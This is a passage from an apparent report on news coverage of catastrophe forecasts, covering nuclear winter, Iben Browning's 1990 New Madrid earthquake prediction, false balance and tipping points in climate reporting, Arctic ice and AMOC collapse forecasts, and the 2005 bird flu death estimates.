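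*Nightline* had followed the norm of balance, and it worked fairly well. The smoke rose to a height between the two guests' forecasts, though Singer was much closer about its effect on the world's climate. Treating the outcome as a test of nuclear winter as a whole was a mistake. Hundreds of separate oil fires burning for months are different from whole cities burning at once, and Kuwait's smoke never reached the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, so it couldn't show what soot does there.

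Forest fires have since provided better evidence. In 2017, fires in British Columbia pushed smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated the soot, causing it to rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. The same process could keep soot from burning cities aloft for years.

### What has held up

Robock, Toon and others studied nuclear winter again in 2007 with modern climate models and found that soot would stay in the stratosphere for years, not months as the models of the 1980s had predicted. A review of this research, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, describes abrupt cooling in both hemispheres that starts within weeks and peaks two to three years after the war.

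In August 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In the smallest war they modeled between India and Pakistan, 5 million tonnes of soot enter the stratosphere and about 255 million people are without food by the end of the second year. In the largest, 47 million tonnes of soot leave about 2.5 billion without food. A war between the United States and Russia produces 150 million tonnes and leaves more than 5 billion without food. Many headlines gave only the last number. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food, and they took the amount of soot as given.

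Scientists mostly disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulation had burned a thinly built suburb, which contained much less fuel than a dense city. Both sides accept that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet.

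Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their effects on the climate, and recommended that government agencies organise systematic comparisons of the models. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* summarised the advice as paying less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. The subtitle of Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) was "Scientists Are Divided", which is accurate as long as readers know that the scientists disagree about how much smoke there would be and how high it would rise.

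The mechanism in the 1983 paper has held up well, and so has the warning that people far from the war could go hungry. The freezing temperatures from the single-column model have not held up as a general prediction, and neither has the idea of a sharp threshold. The claim about extinction also looks weak, since roughly a billion of the world's 2010 population of about 6.7 billion survive in even the worst of the 2022 estimates. Thompson and Schneider were right about extinction, but their model underestimated how long the smoke could last.

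In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and the world economy, with a report due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel's chair, Ana María Cetto Kramis, described it as the fourth UN study of the subject, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). At the panel's first meeting, its deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as The Japan Times reported. Tomonaga stated this conclusion before the research had begun, and it is stronger than the famine estimates support. Reporters who cover the panel in 2027 should compare his statement with what its 21 members find.

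In January 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they knew of nuclear winter from recent media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4% and 9%, remembered it from the 1980s. After 40 years, Sagan's campaign was still better remembered than 15 years of newer and better science. Defense Hub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of research at Johns Hopkins University, describes a collapse in the US government's attention to the subject since the 1980s.

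### Iben Browning's coin toss

The forecast that alarmed the American Midwest in 1990 came from much further outside mainstream science. Iben Browning, a New Mexico business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, sold a newsletter on climate and world affairs for $225 a year. He gave a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake in the New Madrid region within two days of 2 or 3 December 1990. The gravity of the Sun and Moon raises small tides in solid rock as well as in the sea, and Browning thought an unusually high tide would set off a fault that was ready to slip.

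People in the region, which centres on southeastern Missouri, had good reason to worry about earthquakes. Three huge ones struck there in the winter of 1811 to 1812, and seismologists in 1990 put the chance of one of magnitude 6 or more at about 50% within 15 to 30 years. But nearly all of them rejected the idea that anyone could predict the day. The fullest account is by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993), in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. They were not neutral, since Robert Herrmann had called the forecast "alarmist and irresponsible" and another of the four, Arch Johnston, sat on the panel that evaluated it. But they reprint a large collection of the press coverage, so readers can check their account.

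The Memphis *Commercial Appeal* ran its first article on 28 November 1989. *How the media covered the "earthquake"* (Weathers, 1991) reports that the article introduced Browning as "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake" and then quoted earthquake experts who rejected his new forecast. The story was decent by ordinary standards of balance, but describing Browning this way undermined the experts. Goldman advised novices to look at a forecaster's record, and a reader who believed that Browning had predicted the San Francisco earthquake had a sensible reason to trust him over people who said such predictions were impossible.

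The claim was false. Ten days before that earthquake, Browning had told an investment conference that there would probably be several earthquakes around the world and perhaps a volcano or two. An audience member had taped the talk, but newspapers did not report what was on the tape until October 1990, nearly eleven months after the *Commercial Appeal* story.

Browning also had the support of David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and ran the Center for Earthquake Studies at Southeast Missouri State University. In June 1990, Stewart sent officials and seismologists a 13-page memo that vouched for Browning's record. The headlines collected in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Earthquake Prediction* show how much the memo changed the coverage. On 14 July, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* ran the headline "Prediction for Big Quake Attacked". A week later, with Stewart as a source, it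 ran "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously". The Associated Press distributed the second story across the region.

Reporters now had a scientist on each side, so a dispute between one geophysicist and nearly all seismologists could look like an ordinary disagreement. Stewart repeatedly said he was asking only for a fair hearing for the forecast, and he may have been sincere. Newspapers quoted him far more often than Browning. *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast*, a column in the local Southeast Missourian, later admitted that the paper had reported the prediction on Stewart's word alone.

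### How the story fed itself

By the autumn, editors had reason to cover the forecast even if they didn't take it seriously. Weathers describes a loop in which the public reacted whenever the prediction made headlines, and those reactions led to more headlines. News outlets ran stories about people buying earthquake insurance and officials holding drills. Each article could be accurate and newsworthy by itself, but it also reminded readers of 3 December.

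A magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the region on 26 September. Nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size had occurred in or near the zone since 1900, so this one was not evidence that Browning was right. But many residents had never felt one before. In November NBC interviewed Browning and Stewart on *Unsolved Mysteries*, along with a government seismologist who rebutted them, and then cut straight to an advertisement for its drama about an earthquake destroying Los Angeles.

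School closures could lead to more closures even if no one believed the forecast. Officials told Education Week (1990) that they did not necessarily believe Browning but expected many parents to keep their children at home. States paid schools according to attendance, so opening with half-empty classrooms would cost them money. Districts announced closures, parents elsewhere took these as a sign that educators were worried, and more districts followed. Missouri officials expected up to 40,000 students to be out of school and could not remember so many closures ahead of an event, according to Los Angeles Times' *New Madrid Quake Prediction Makes Some Shake While Others Want to Party*.

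Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. In St. Louis, a Red Cross chapter almost ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides. Many people who took these precautions may have been unsure about Browning's prediction, and the region's long-term risk was reason enough to buy insurance.

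By 3 December more than 200 news organisations had reporters in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people. Weathers reports that the reporters were reduced to interviewing each other. Jim Paxton, editor of *The Paducah Sun* in Kentucky, had stopped printing earthquake stories a week earlier because he thought the media had played a major part in creating the fear. The five days passed without an earthquake.

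### The scientists' late reply

Most seismologists hoped the story would go away if they ignored it. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the US Geological Survey, had received about 300 predictions since 1977 and had declined to investigate most of them. When state emergency managers asked it in May 1990 to assess Browning's prediction, it declined again. The Geological Survey did not request a full evaluation until 20 September. A working group wrote one in less than two weeks, and the agencies released it on 18 October. The report rejected the forecast point by point and got front-page coverage.

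Three days later the *Post-Dispatch* and the *Dallas Morning News* revealed that Stewart had backed a psychic's earthquake prediction in North Carolina in the 1970s. The number of school closures still kept growing. Families and districts had already made their plans, and some schools still expected empty classrooms.

The scientists' earlier message had been confusing too. Seismologists told reporters that nobody could predict earthquakes, but that a damaging one was always possible. Many people took the second half as an admission that Browning might be right. The seismologists didn't say how small the chance was on any given day. Memphis State University estimated the probability of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the zone in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000. Printing that number beside Browning's 50% would have shown readers how much the estimates differed.

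Memphis State was also the only organisation that routinely sent out a rebuttal with its earthquake safety leaflets. Spence and colleagues had what they call a subjective impression that this made people in the Memphis area calmer, which is partly why they recommend quick rebuttals. There is evidence against this impression. They report that Memphis's Peabody Hotel, usually full at that time of year, was about 15% occupied, and Weathers, who wrote for a Memphis magazine, describes a city full of earthquake parties and nightmares.

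### What a quiet day could prove

The lack of an earthquake at New Madrid on 3 December was weaker evidence against Browning's method than it looked. There was a 50% chance of no earthquake if the method worked, and no earthquake was almost certain if it was worthless, so the quiet day about halved the odds in the method's favour. A reader who began at even odds should have ended at 2 to 1 against, which is still a 33% chance that the method was sound.

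An earthquake, even one that happened by chance, would have raised Browning's credibility far more than a miss would lower it. By Memphis State's figure, a magnitude 7 earthquake in those two days was 30,000 times more likely if Browning was right than if he was wrong. Even a reader who had given the method one chance in 1,000 of being right should then have put the odds at about 30 to 1 in its favor. Browning's wider window and smaller minimum size would lower these numbers, but not enough to change the conclusion.

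The calculation changes if it includes Browning's other forecasts for the same days. Browning also gave about even chances to large earthquakes in Tokyo and on California's Hayward fault. Stewart's memo put the chance of at least one of the three earthquakes at 87%, so three misses cut the odds by a factor of nearly eight. Browning was also virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north. That forecast should have been easy to get right, because about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 strike the world each year. The Geological Survey's catalogue lists none that large anywhere from 25 November to 10 December. But most of the coverage was about New Madrid, and people who followed only that forecast saw just one miss, on an event Browning had given about even chances.

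The better case against Browning was available months before December, and it began with the idea that tides would trigger the earthquake. The tide on 3 December would be only 0.6% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and neither had set off a significant earthquake. It would change the stress on the fault by less than the weather often does. Browning also blamed a 179-year tidal cycle for the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812, but they began before that cycle reached its peak.

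The working group also compared the "dates of geological danger" that Browning had published since 1985 with actual earthquakes and eruptions, and found that they matched no better than chance. Six days before Mount St. Helens erupted, Browning did tell an audience in Oregon that it would probably erupt within about a week, but by then the side of the mountain was bulging outwards by about two metres a day and geologists were giving the same warning. None of this needed new research, and Memphis State had published much of the argument about tides by early July, before the *Post-Dispatch* reported that people were taking the prediction seriously.

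Surveys suggest that when the predicted earthquake did not happen, some people wrongly concluded that the long-term risk was lower too. *Quake, rattle and roll* (Southeast Missourian, 1998) reports that the sociologist John Farley surveyed residents by telephone four times between October 1990 and May 1993. In October 1990, 51% of 582 people thought an earthquake "very likely" in the next 10 to 15 years, which was close to what seismologists were telling the public. By February 1991 the share had fallen to 34.6%, although two quiet days in December were almost no evidence about the next 15 years. The drop in coverage could also explain the change, since people tend to think a danger more likely when they have just heard about it.

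Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that some people came to see the media's earthquake messages as more believable, some saw them as less believable, and others did not change their minds. By 1998, local officials said that many families had let their emergency supplies run down. Schools kept up their earthquake drills, and new schools had to meet stricter building rules, so the gains written into law lasted longer. Browning's prediction was not the only cause of those gains, because the San Francisco earthquake had already pushed the region to prepare.

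### Reporters who did not believe the story

James Dearing wanted to know whether journalists who wrote about such forecasts found them credible. Dunwoody explains in *Research On Reporting* that Dearing collected 393 articles from 26 American newspapers on three maverick claims: Browning's forecast, Peter Duesberg's argument that HIV does not cause AIDS, and the 1989 announcement of cold fusion, a supposed way to get nuclear energy from a tabletop experiment. Trained coders marked which parts of each article supported the maverick and which expressed doubt. Dearing also sent questionnaires to the reporters and got usable answers from 44 of them, about 60%.

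Of those 44, 78% said the theorists and their theories were not credible, yet most of the stories were more supportive than critical. Most of the reporters (82%) thought journalists should be more critical of such claims, though 66% thought mavericks help science progress.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. If the journalists replied after the claims had collapsed, some may have remembered being more sceptical than they were. The figures also combine three controversies, and Dunwoody does not give separate results for Browning. But the New Madrid case suggests how a sceptic could write supportive stories without being dishonest. A reporter covering a school closure describes what the school is doing and why, and has no obvious reason to explain tidal stress.

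Conrad Smith's study of the Browning coverage, which Dunwoody also describes, fits this explanation. Smith examined 68 stories in five major newspapers and eight on the networks' evening news. The coverage began uncritically, became more sceptical when government scientists denounced the forecast in October, and then returned to the human drama. Science and environment reporters wrote more critical stories than their colleagues, but editors seldom assigned them to the story. *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* each ran only one story by these reporters. *The Washington Post*, which was among the more sceptical outlets, used them for three of its four stories.

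Smith had taken up the subject because the same five newspapers had published only eight stories about a scientifically respectable forecast of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which caused $6 billion of damage. Government scientists had said in 1988 that the stretch of fault that later broke had a 30% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years. That forecast was useful to anyone deciding whether to reinforce a house, but it gave editors no specific date to plan coverage around.

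Seismologists blamed the press for all this. According to Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About 'Quack' Quake Predictions*, Max Wyss of the University of Colorado complained that the media had not bothered to check the forecast, and wrote to the CBS anchor Dan Rather about it. Rather was a reasonable choice, since Smith ranked *CBS Evening News* among the least sceptical outlets. But in a letter titled *Earthquake Rumblings*, Gever objected to the general charge, with some justification. Reporters had quoted hostile experts from the first article onwards, though they had mostly failed to check Browning's record, which required no knowledge of seismology.

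### What two cases can establish

The New Madrid case shows that newspapers can help a forecast spread even while quoting experts against it in story after story, so a quote from the other side is not always enough to prevent a scare. Nuclear winter shows that a forecast can lose its most dramatic claim and still turn out to be partly right, after most of the public has stopped listening.

Case histories are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because people write them about the episodes that went memorably wrong. The evaluation council had ignored most of about 300 predictions, and hardly any of them caused a regional panic. Its decision to ignore Browning looks foolish in hindsight, but if ignoring a forecaster works 299 times in 300, it may be a good policy despite one serious failure. Answering every crank in public could give some of them an audience they would never have found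 otherwise.

They also make it hard to separate causes. Browning's forecast arrived within weeks of the San Francisco earthquake, and a tremor, a television drama and a government report on likely damage in St. Louis followed in 1990. Nobody can know how that year would have gone without Stewart's memo, or with a rebuttal in June. Paxton's ban on earthquake stories may have calmed readers in Paducah or left them with only television. To find out, someone would have had to survey Paducah and a similar town whose newspaper kept printing the stories.

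## Studies of climate coverage: balance and tipping points

A content analysis avoids the selection problem of case histories because researchers choose the articles by a fixed rule. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the content analysis that made false balance a research subject, sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, published from 1988 to 2002. It excluded editorials, columns and letters.

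They then coded how each story treated the claim that people were warming the planet. Of the 340 stories that addressed it, 53% gave roughly equal attention to that claim and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% mostly cast doubt on it. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human role. Balanced coverage became dominant from 1990, when a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began to appear regularly in the news.

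Boykoff and Boykoff compared newspaper coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. That benchmark is fair for the later years but harsh for the early 1990s. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC described the warming so far as about the same size as natural variation and did not expect clear proof of a human cause for a decade or more. A reporter who gave human and natural causes equal attention in 1991 was therefore much closer to the science than one who did so in 2001, but both count equally toward the 53%.

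Boykoff and Boykoff also coded stories about how to respond to climate change. About 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, mandatory ones. The researchers said this was also biased, because scientists had called for immediate action. The science journalist John Fleck did not dispute the finding about causes, but objected in Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) and again in Inkstain (2008) that the study mixed up what science finds with what people ought to do. Fleck was right, because climate scientists can estimate how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but voters can accept the estimate and still disagree about a carbon tax. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers is better evidence about the chance of a catastrophe than about whether governments should halt development.

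### How the pattern faded

Later studies found much less balance. In *Beyond false balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) coded 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in leading news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Only 2 to 4% challenged any one of four basic claims: that the planet is warming, that humans are the main cause, that this is dangerous and that emissions must fall. Yet nearly a fifth mentioned or quoted "contrarians", people who publicly reject those claims.

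Most reporters quoted contrarians to rebut them. More than 69% of the articles that mentioned contrarians portrayed them negatively, for example by pointing out that they had no expertise in climate science. Writers who agreed with the contrarians mostly argued the case in their own words instead of quoting them. One columnist, Christopher Booker of *The Daily Telegraph*, wrote 48% of the British articles that challenged the consensus.

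McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) made the largest count, in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and excluded those that took no position on the cause of climate change.

| Study | Articles on the cause | Stressed the human role | Gave equal weight | Mostly doubtful |
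|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | 340 | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 | 2,662 | 90% | 6% | 4% |

The two rows cover different newspapers, and the second includes opinion pieces and letters. But *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* are in both studies, and in the later one they gave equal weight in only 7% and 4% of their articles respectively, so most of the change is probably real. Accuracy fell to 82% in 2010, after contrarians publicised emails that hackers had stolen from climate researchers, and reached 96% in 2015. The most accurate paper in the sample, the *Toronto Star* (97%), and the least accurate, the *National Post* (71%), were both Canadian.

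Both later studies required little of an article to count it as accurate. One article that McAllister and colleagues give as an example of accurate coverage reports a senator's plan for a bill to cut emissions. It takes for granted that humans are causing climate change and explains none of the evidence. Brüggemann and Engesser excluded anyone who had written only one climate article, so most of their sample was written by people who knew the subject, unlike most of the New Madrid coverage.

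Other researchers were slow to notice the change. They had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as proof that the problem continued. McAllister and colleagues concluded that it was time to stop making blanket statements about balanced climate coverage. But they also mention a 2020 study by Rachel Wetts in which press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much newspaper coverage as those supporting it. False balance about the cause of warming had become rare by 2019, but balance could still mislead readers about other aspects of climate change.

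### When the minority raises the alarm

The minority in these studies denied a danger that most experts accepted, so only some of the lessons apply to the forecasters in this report, who assert a danger that most experts doubt or think less likely.

Counting quotations is a poor way to measure bias, because a newspaper can quote a dissenter in every story and treat the dissenter as a fool each time. How an article introduces the speaker and what it puts next to the quotation matter more. The choice of claim matters as well. In the same newspapers, 53% of coverage was balanced on the cause of warming and 78% on the remedy.

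The case for dismissing the minority is weaker when the minority is forecasting a catastrophe. Reporters could dismiss climate denial because decades of measurements contradicted it. Nobody has measurements that rule out a future catastrophe, and Price's argument about unequal mistakes favours the person giving the warning. Alarming forecasts also depend less on a norm of balance to get into the news, because a scientist's prediction of disaster can be the main subject of a story, whereas a climate denier usually appears as the other side of someone else's.

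Existing studies can't show how often climate journalists exaggerate, because McAllister and colleagues had no category for articles that present the danger as greater than most scientists think it is. If a newspaper reported that human emissions would shut down the Atlantic's currents next year, their coders would have marked the article accurate because it gets the cause right. Finding exaggeration requires different evidence, and coverage of tipping points is a good place to start.

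### How a metaphor reached the climate

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate system sustains itself. An ice sheet, for example, gets lower as it melts, and air is warmer at lower altitudes, so past some point the melting can continue even if the climate stops warming.

The phrase "tipping point" came from sociology, where Morton Grodzins used it in 1957 for white residents' sudden departure from racially mixed neighbourhoods. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made it popular in 2000. In 2004 the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber suggested several expressions to a BBC reporter, including "switch-and-choke points", and the reporter picked "tipping point". In December 2005 James Hansen of NASA told an audience of geophysicists that the world was on the "precipice of climate system tipping points".

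Van der Hel, Hellsten and Steen (2018), in *Tipping Points and Climate Change*, traced the phrase "tipping point" through 326 newspaper articles and 301 scientific ones from 2005 to 2014. Newspapers took up the phrase first. In 2007 they published 61 of the articles in the sample, while scientists published seven. By 2009 the numbers were almost equal, at 33 and 30, and scientists were using the phrase as a technical term. From about 2011 journalists often used it to mean any big change, and politicians picked it up for speeches at climate conferences.

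Scientists chose the vivid phrase "tipping point" to get the public's attention, reporters spread it, and a research field developed around it. The usual account of science news, in which researchers publish a finding and reporters then overstate it, fits this history poorly. Hulme, in *Metaphors*, argues that the phrase even changed what climate scientists tried to find out and what funders paid for.

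Some newspaper coverage did leave out scientists' hedges. In 2005 Ron Lindsay and Jinlun Zhang published the first peer-reviewed paper on a climate tipping point, which was about Arctic sea ice. They wrote that the years around 1990 "could be considered a tipping point", and that a long cool period might still reverse the loss. That same year, Steve Connor of *The Independent* described a fear that the Arctic had reached a point "beyond which nothing can reverse the continual loss of sea ice".

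### Does the phrase inform or confuse?

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues urge scientists to use the phrase much less. They argue that it suggests a change that is abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying, although many of the things scientists call tipping points lack at least one of these features. Ice sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it can take many centuries. Arctic summer sea ice, where the scientific use of the phrase began, is generally no longer considered a tipping point, because the ice shrinks roughly in proportion to the warming and could grow back if the planet cooled. Kopp had made part of this case in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016).

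They also worry about false precision. Politicians agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and many people now believe that 1.5°C is a physical threshold. Interviews and surveys suggest that even delegates at the 2017 climate negotiations often made this mistake. Kopp told Grist that if people think scientists called 1.5°C a tipping point, and nothing happens when the world passes it, scientists will lose credibility. The paper suggests replacing "tipping points" with "potential surprises", which is more accurate about the uncertainty but probably too bland for newspapers to use.

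Tim Lenton, who helped establish the phrase "tipping points" in climate science, replied in the same Grist article that tipping points are real and that the paper could give readers the false impression that they don't exist. He added that, in his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks. Neither side had much evidence about how the phrase affects audiences, and Kopp and colleagues admit that few studies have tested this.

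Researchers have continued to argue about how to define a tipping point. Lenton co-wrote *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers tried to bring the different uses of the term together. In *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (2025), Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox point out that crossing a threshold does not automatically commit a system to tipping, and that the length of the overshoot matters. In *To tip or not to tip* (2026), Börner and Dijkstra proposed a definition that doesn't require the change to be abrupt or irreversible. They warn that tipping theory could lose its standing, as catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics fashionable in the 1970s, did after people applied it too loosely.

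Kopp and colleagues have the better case about clarity, at least for journalists, because a reporter can nearly always replace "tipping point" with a sentence on what would change, how quickly, and whether it could be reversed. Lenton is right that the dangers remain even if scientists rename them.

### Peter Wadhams and the ice-free Arctic

Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist who had studied sea ice from submarines since the 1970s, expected the Arctic's summer ice to vanish much sooner than most of his colleagues did. In September 2012 the ice shrank to a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres. Wadhams told *The Guardian* that it was collapsing and the process would "probably be complete" by 2015 or 2016. The headline, "Arctic expert predicts final collapse of sea ice within four years", left out the "probably" but otherwise matched what he had said.

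The forecast relied on the volume of the ice, which had fallen by more than three-quarters since 1979. Volume had fallen faster than area because the ice was also getting thinner. A curve drawn through the yearly volumes and extended forwards reached zero within a few years.

Other scientists objected that a curve is not a physical explanation. Thin ice loses heat to the winter air more quickly than thick ice, so it grows back faster, which slows the decline. The thickest ice, against Greenland and northern Canada, would melt last. A few unusually warm years can also make a trend look steeper than it is. Most climate models projected an ice-free summer decades later.

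In August 2016 *The Guardian* interviewed Wadhams again, under the headline "Next year or the year after, the Arctic will be free of ice". In the interview, Wadhams said he meant the central Arctic, and that about a million square kilometres of ice would remain along the coasts. Scientists usually count the Arctic as ice-free when less than a million square kilometres of ice is left, so his meaning was close to the standard one, but a reader of the headline would probably imagine open water everywhere.

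The date was a much bigger problem than the definition. The summer minimum was about 4.1 million square kilometres in 2016 and about 4.6 million in both 2017 and 2018. The 2015 minimum of about 4.4 million, more than four times the ice-free threshold, was already public when the second interview appeared. Goldman's advice to check an expert's record works well for a forecast with such a short deadline. One sentence about the 2015 minimum would have been more useful to readers than a quotation from a rival.

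The 2012 record still stood after the summer of 2025. That year, Mark England and colleagues reported that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline for about 20 years, and concluded that natural variation had temporarily offset the effect of warming. The IPCC's 2021 report considers it likely that the Arctic will be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050. Wadhams was right that the Arctic was heading towards ice-free summers, but his dates were too early, probably by decades. People who reject climate science altogether have quoted the missed dates ever since.

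### A collapse between 2025 and 2095

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Meltwater and extra rain make the surface water less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. The current then weakens and brings less salt north, which can weaken it further. A collapse would cool northern Europe severely and shift rainfall in the tropics.

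In July 2023 the climate physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, both of the University of Copenhagen, published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. In the second sentence of the abstract, they acknowledge that IPCC assessments suggest a full collapse is unlikely this century. The abstract ends with their own estimate, a collapse "around mid-century" if emissions continue on their current path.

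Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, according to the World Climate Research Programme, so the Ditlevsens used records of sea surface temperature south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, as a stand-in. They looked for larger swings and slower recoveries, two warning signs that a system close to tipping should show, much as a ball in a bowl rolls further after a push and takes longer to return if the bowl gets shallower. The temperature record showed both.

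To estimate when the circulation would collapse, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that whatever is destabilising it grows at a steady rate towards a critical value. In their model, the square of the recovery rate then falls in a straight line, and the circulation tips when the line reaches zero. The result is very sensitive to the data. If the squared rate had fallen by 50% in a century, the collapse would be another 100 years away, but if the true fall were 40%, it would be 150 years away.

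The Ditlevsens gave a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095 for the collapse. *The Guardian* reported the whole range, the condition about emissions and the IPCC's contrary view, but its headline, reproduced in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*, gave only the earliest date. Read as a probability, the interval leaves about a 2.5% chance of a collapse before 2025, which means the forecasters thought a collapse that early very unlikely. A headline saying that the circulation could last until 2095 would have been just as accurate. The headline also named the wrong current, because winds drive most of the Gulf Stream and would keep it flowing if the overturning stopped. EarthSky called the collapse "imminent" and said the paper was in *Nature*, but it had appeared in the less selective *Nature Communications*.

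Like journalists, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen dropped a hedge. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they wrote that the temperature record only "marginally fulfilled" the conditions for an early warning, but they left this out of the published abstract. They did replace the draft's date of 2057 with the vaguer "mid-century", which better suits a 70-year interval. Near the end of the paper, they acknowledge that other mechanisms may be at work and that the true uncertainty may be larger. A reporter on a deadline who read only the abstract and the press release could easily have missed these caveats.

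Critics mostly questioned the assumptions. Temperatures south of Greenland respond to winds and clouds as well as to the circulation, and nobody knows whether the circulation would approach a threshold steadily. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, and got dates from 2050 to 8065, a range so wide that it suggests the historical data can't provide a useful date.

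The Atlantic overturning circulation may not have a single threshold for collapse. A review that Kopp and colleagues cite puts the threshold between 1.4 and 8°C of warming, with low confidence. In at least some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.

More recent research is divided, though less so about this century. The IPCC's 2021 report expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that it weakened but kept going in 34 models under extreme warming, partly because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to pull deep water to the surface. That same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in simulations running past 2100, the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of high-emission runs and 25% of low-emission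 runs.

The Ditlevsens' mid-century date is still a minority forecast, but their broader concern has gained support. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic governments that policymakers had greatly underestimated the risk. No collapse came in 2025, an outcome that was almost certain under the paper's forecast. Someone who remembered only the headline might count the forecast as another failed prediction, like Wadhams's.

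### What the public has heard

Polls give conflicting impressions of how well people know what a tipping point is. In 2021 Ipsos MORI asked people in the G20 countries whether the Earth was approaching tipping points because of human activity, and 73% agreed. But the question contained both the term and the claim, so someone who had never heard of tipping points could agree just because they were worried about the climate.

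Rob Bellamy's 2023 survey of the British public found, as Kopp and colleagues summarise it, that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts that society could respond to them effectively. After nearly two decades of headlines, the phrase was familiar to editors and politicians but much less so to readers.

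## Studies of pandemic coverage: overstated and understated threats

Forecasts about epidemics can often be tested within months, while most climate forecasts take decades. This makes it easier to see when journalists overstated or understated the threat of an epidemic, and they did both between 2005 and 2020.

### Bird flu and the 150 million

In September 2005 the UN put David Nabarro in charge of its preparations for a flu pandemic. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia. They had apparently all caught it from birds, but scientists feared that it would start to spread from person to person. Nabarro told the BBC that a pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. The BBC's story, reproduced in the University of Oxford class handout *3rd Year Week 2 MT05*, had the headline "Bird flu 'could kill 150m people'" but gave the full range in its first sentence.

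A range of 5 to 150 million deaths mostly reflects how little anyone knew about the likely toll. The headline gave only the largest number. It omitted that the virus would first have to become able to spread easily among people, and that Nabarro had said the world's response would determine whether the toll was at the low or high end of the range.

The World Health Organization (WHO) responded with an estimate of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The Irish Times' *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m* noted that news reports had widely quoted Nabarro's top figure. An earlier headline had overstated the forecast, but "dismisses" also overstated the WHO's retraction. According to The Independent, the WHO's spokesman called 150 million a less reasonable basis for planning but did not call it wrong or implausible.

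Nabarro's forecast was also close to expert opinion. The Independent reported that scientists' predictions ranged from under 2 million to 360 million deaths. CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* had earlier reported an estimate of up to 100 million from a WHO regional director, Shigeru Omi, and one of 177 million from Michael Osterholm, who runs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP. Henry Niman, a medical researcher in Pittsburgh, said a billion people could conceivably die if the virus kept killing 72% of those it infected. The head of the WHO's flu programme rejected that figure as unscientific.

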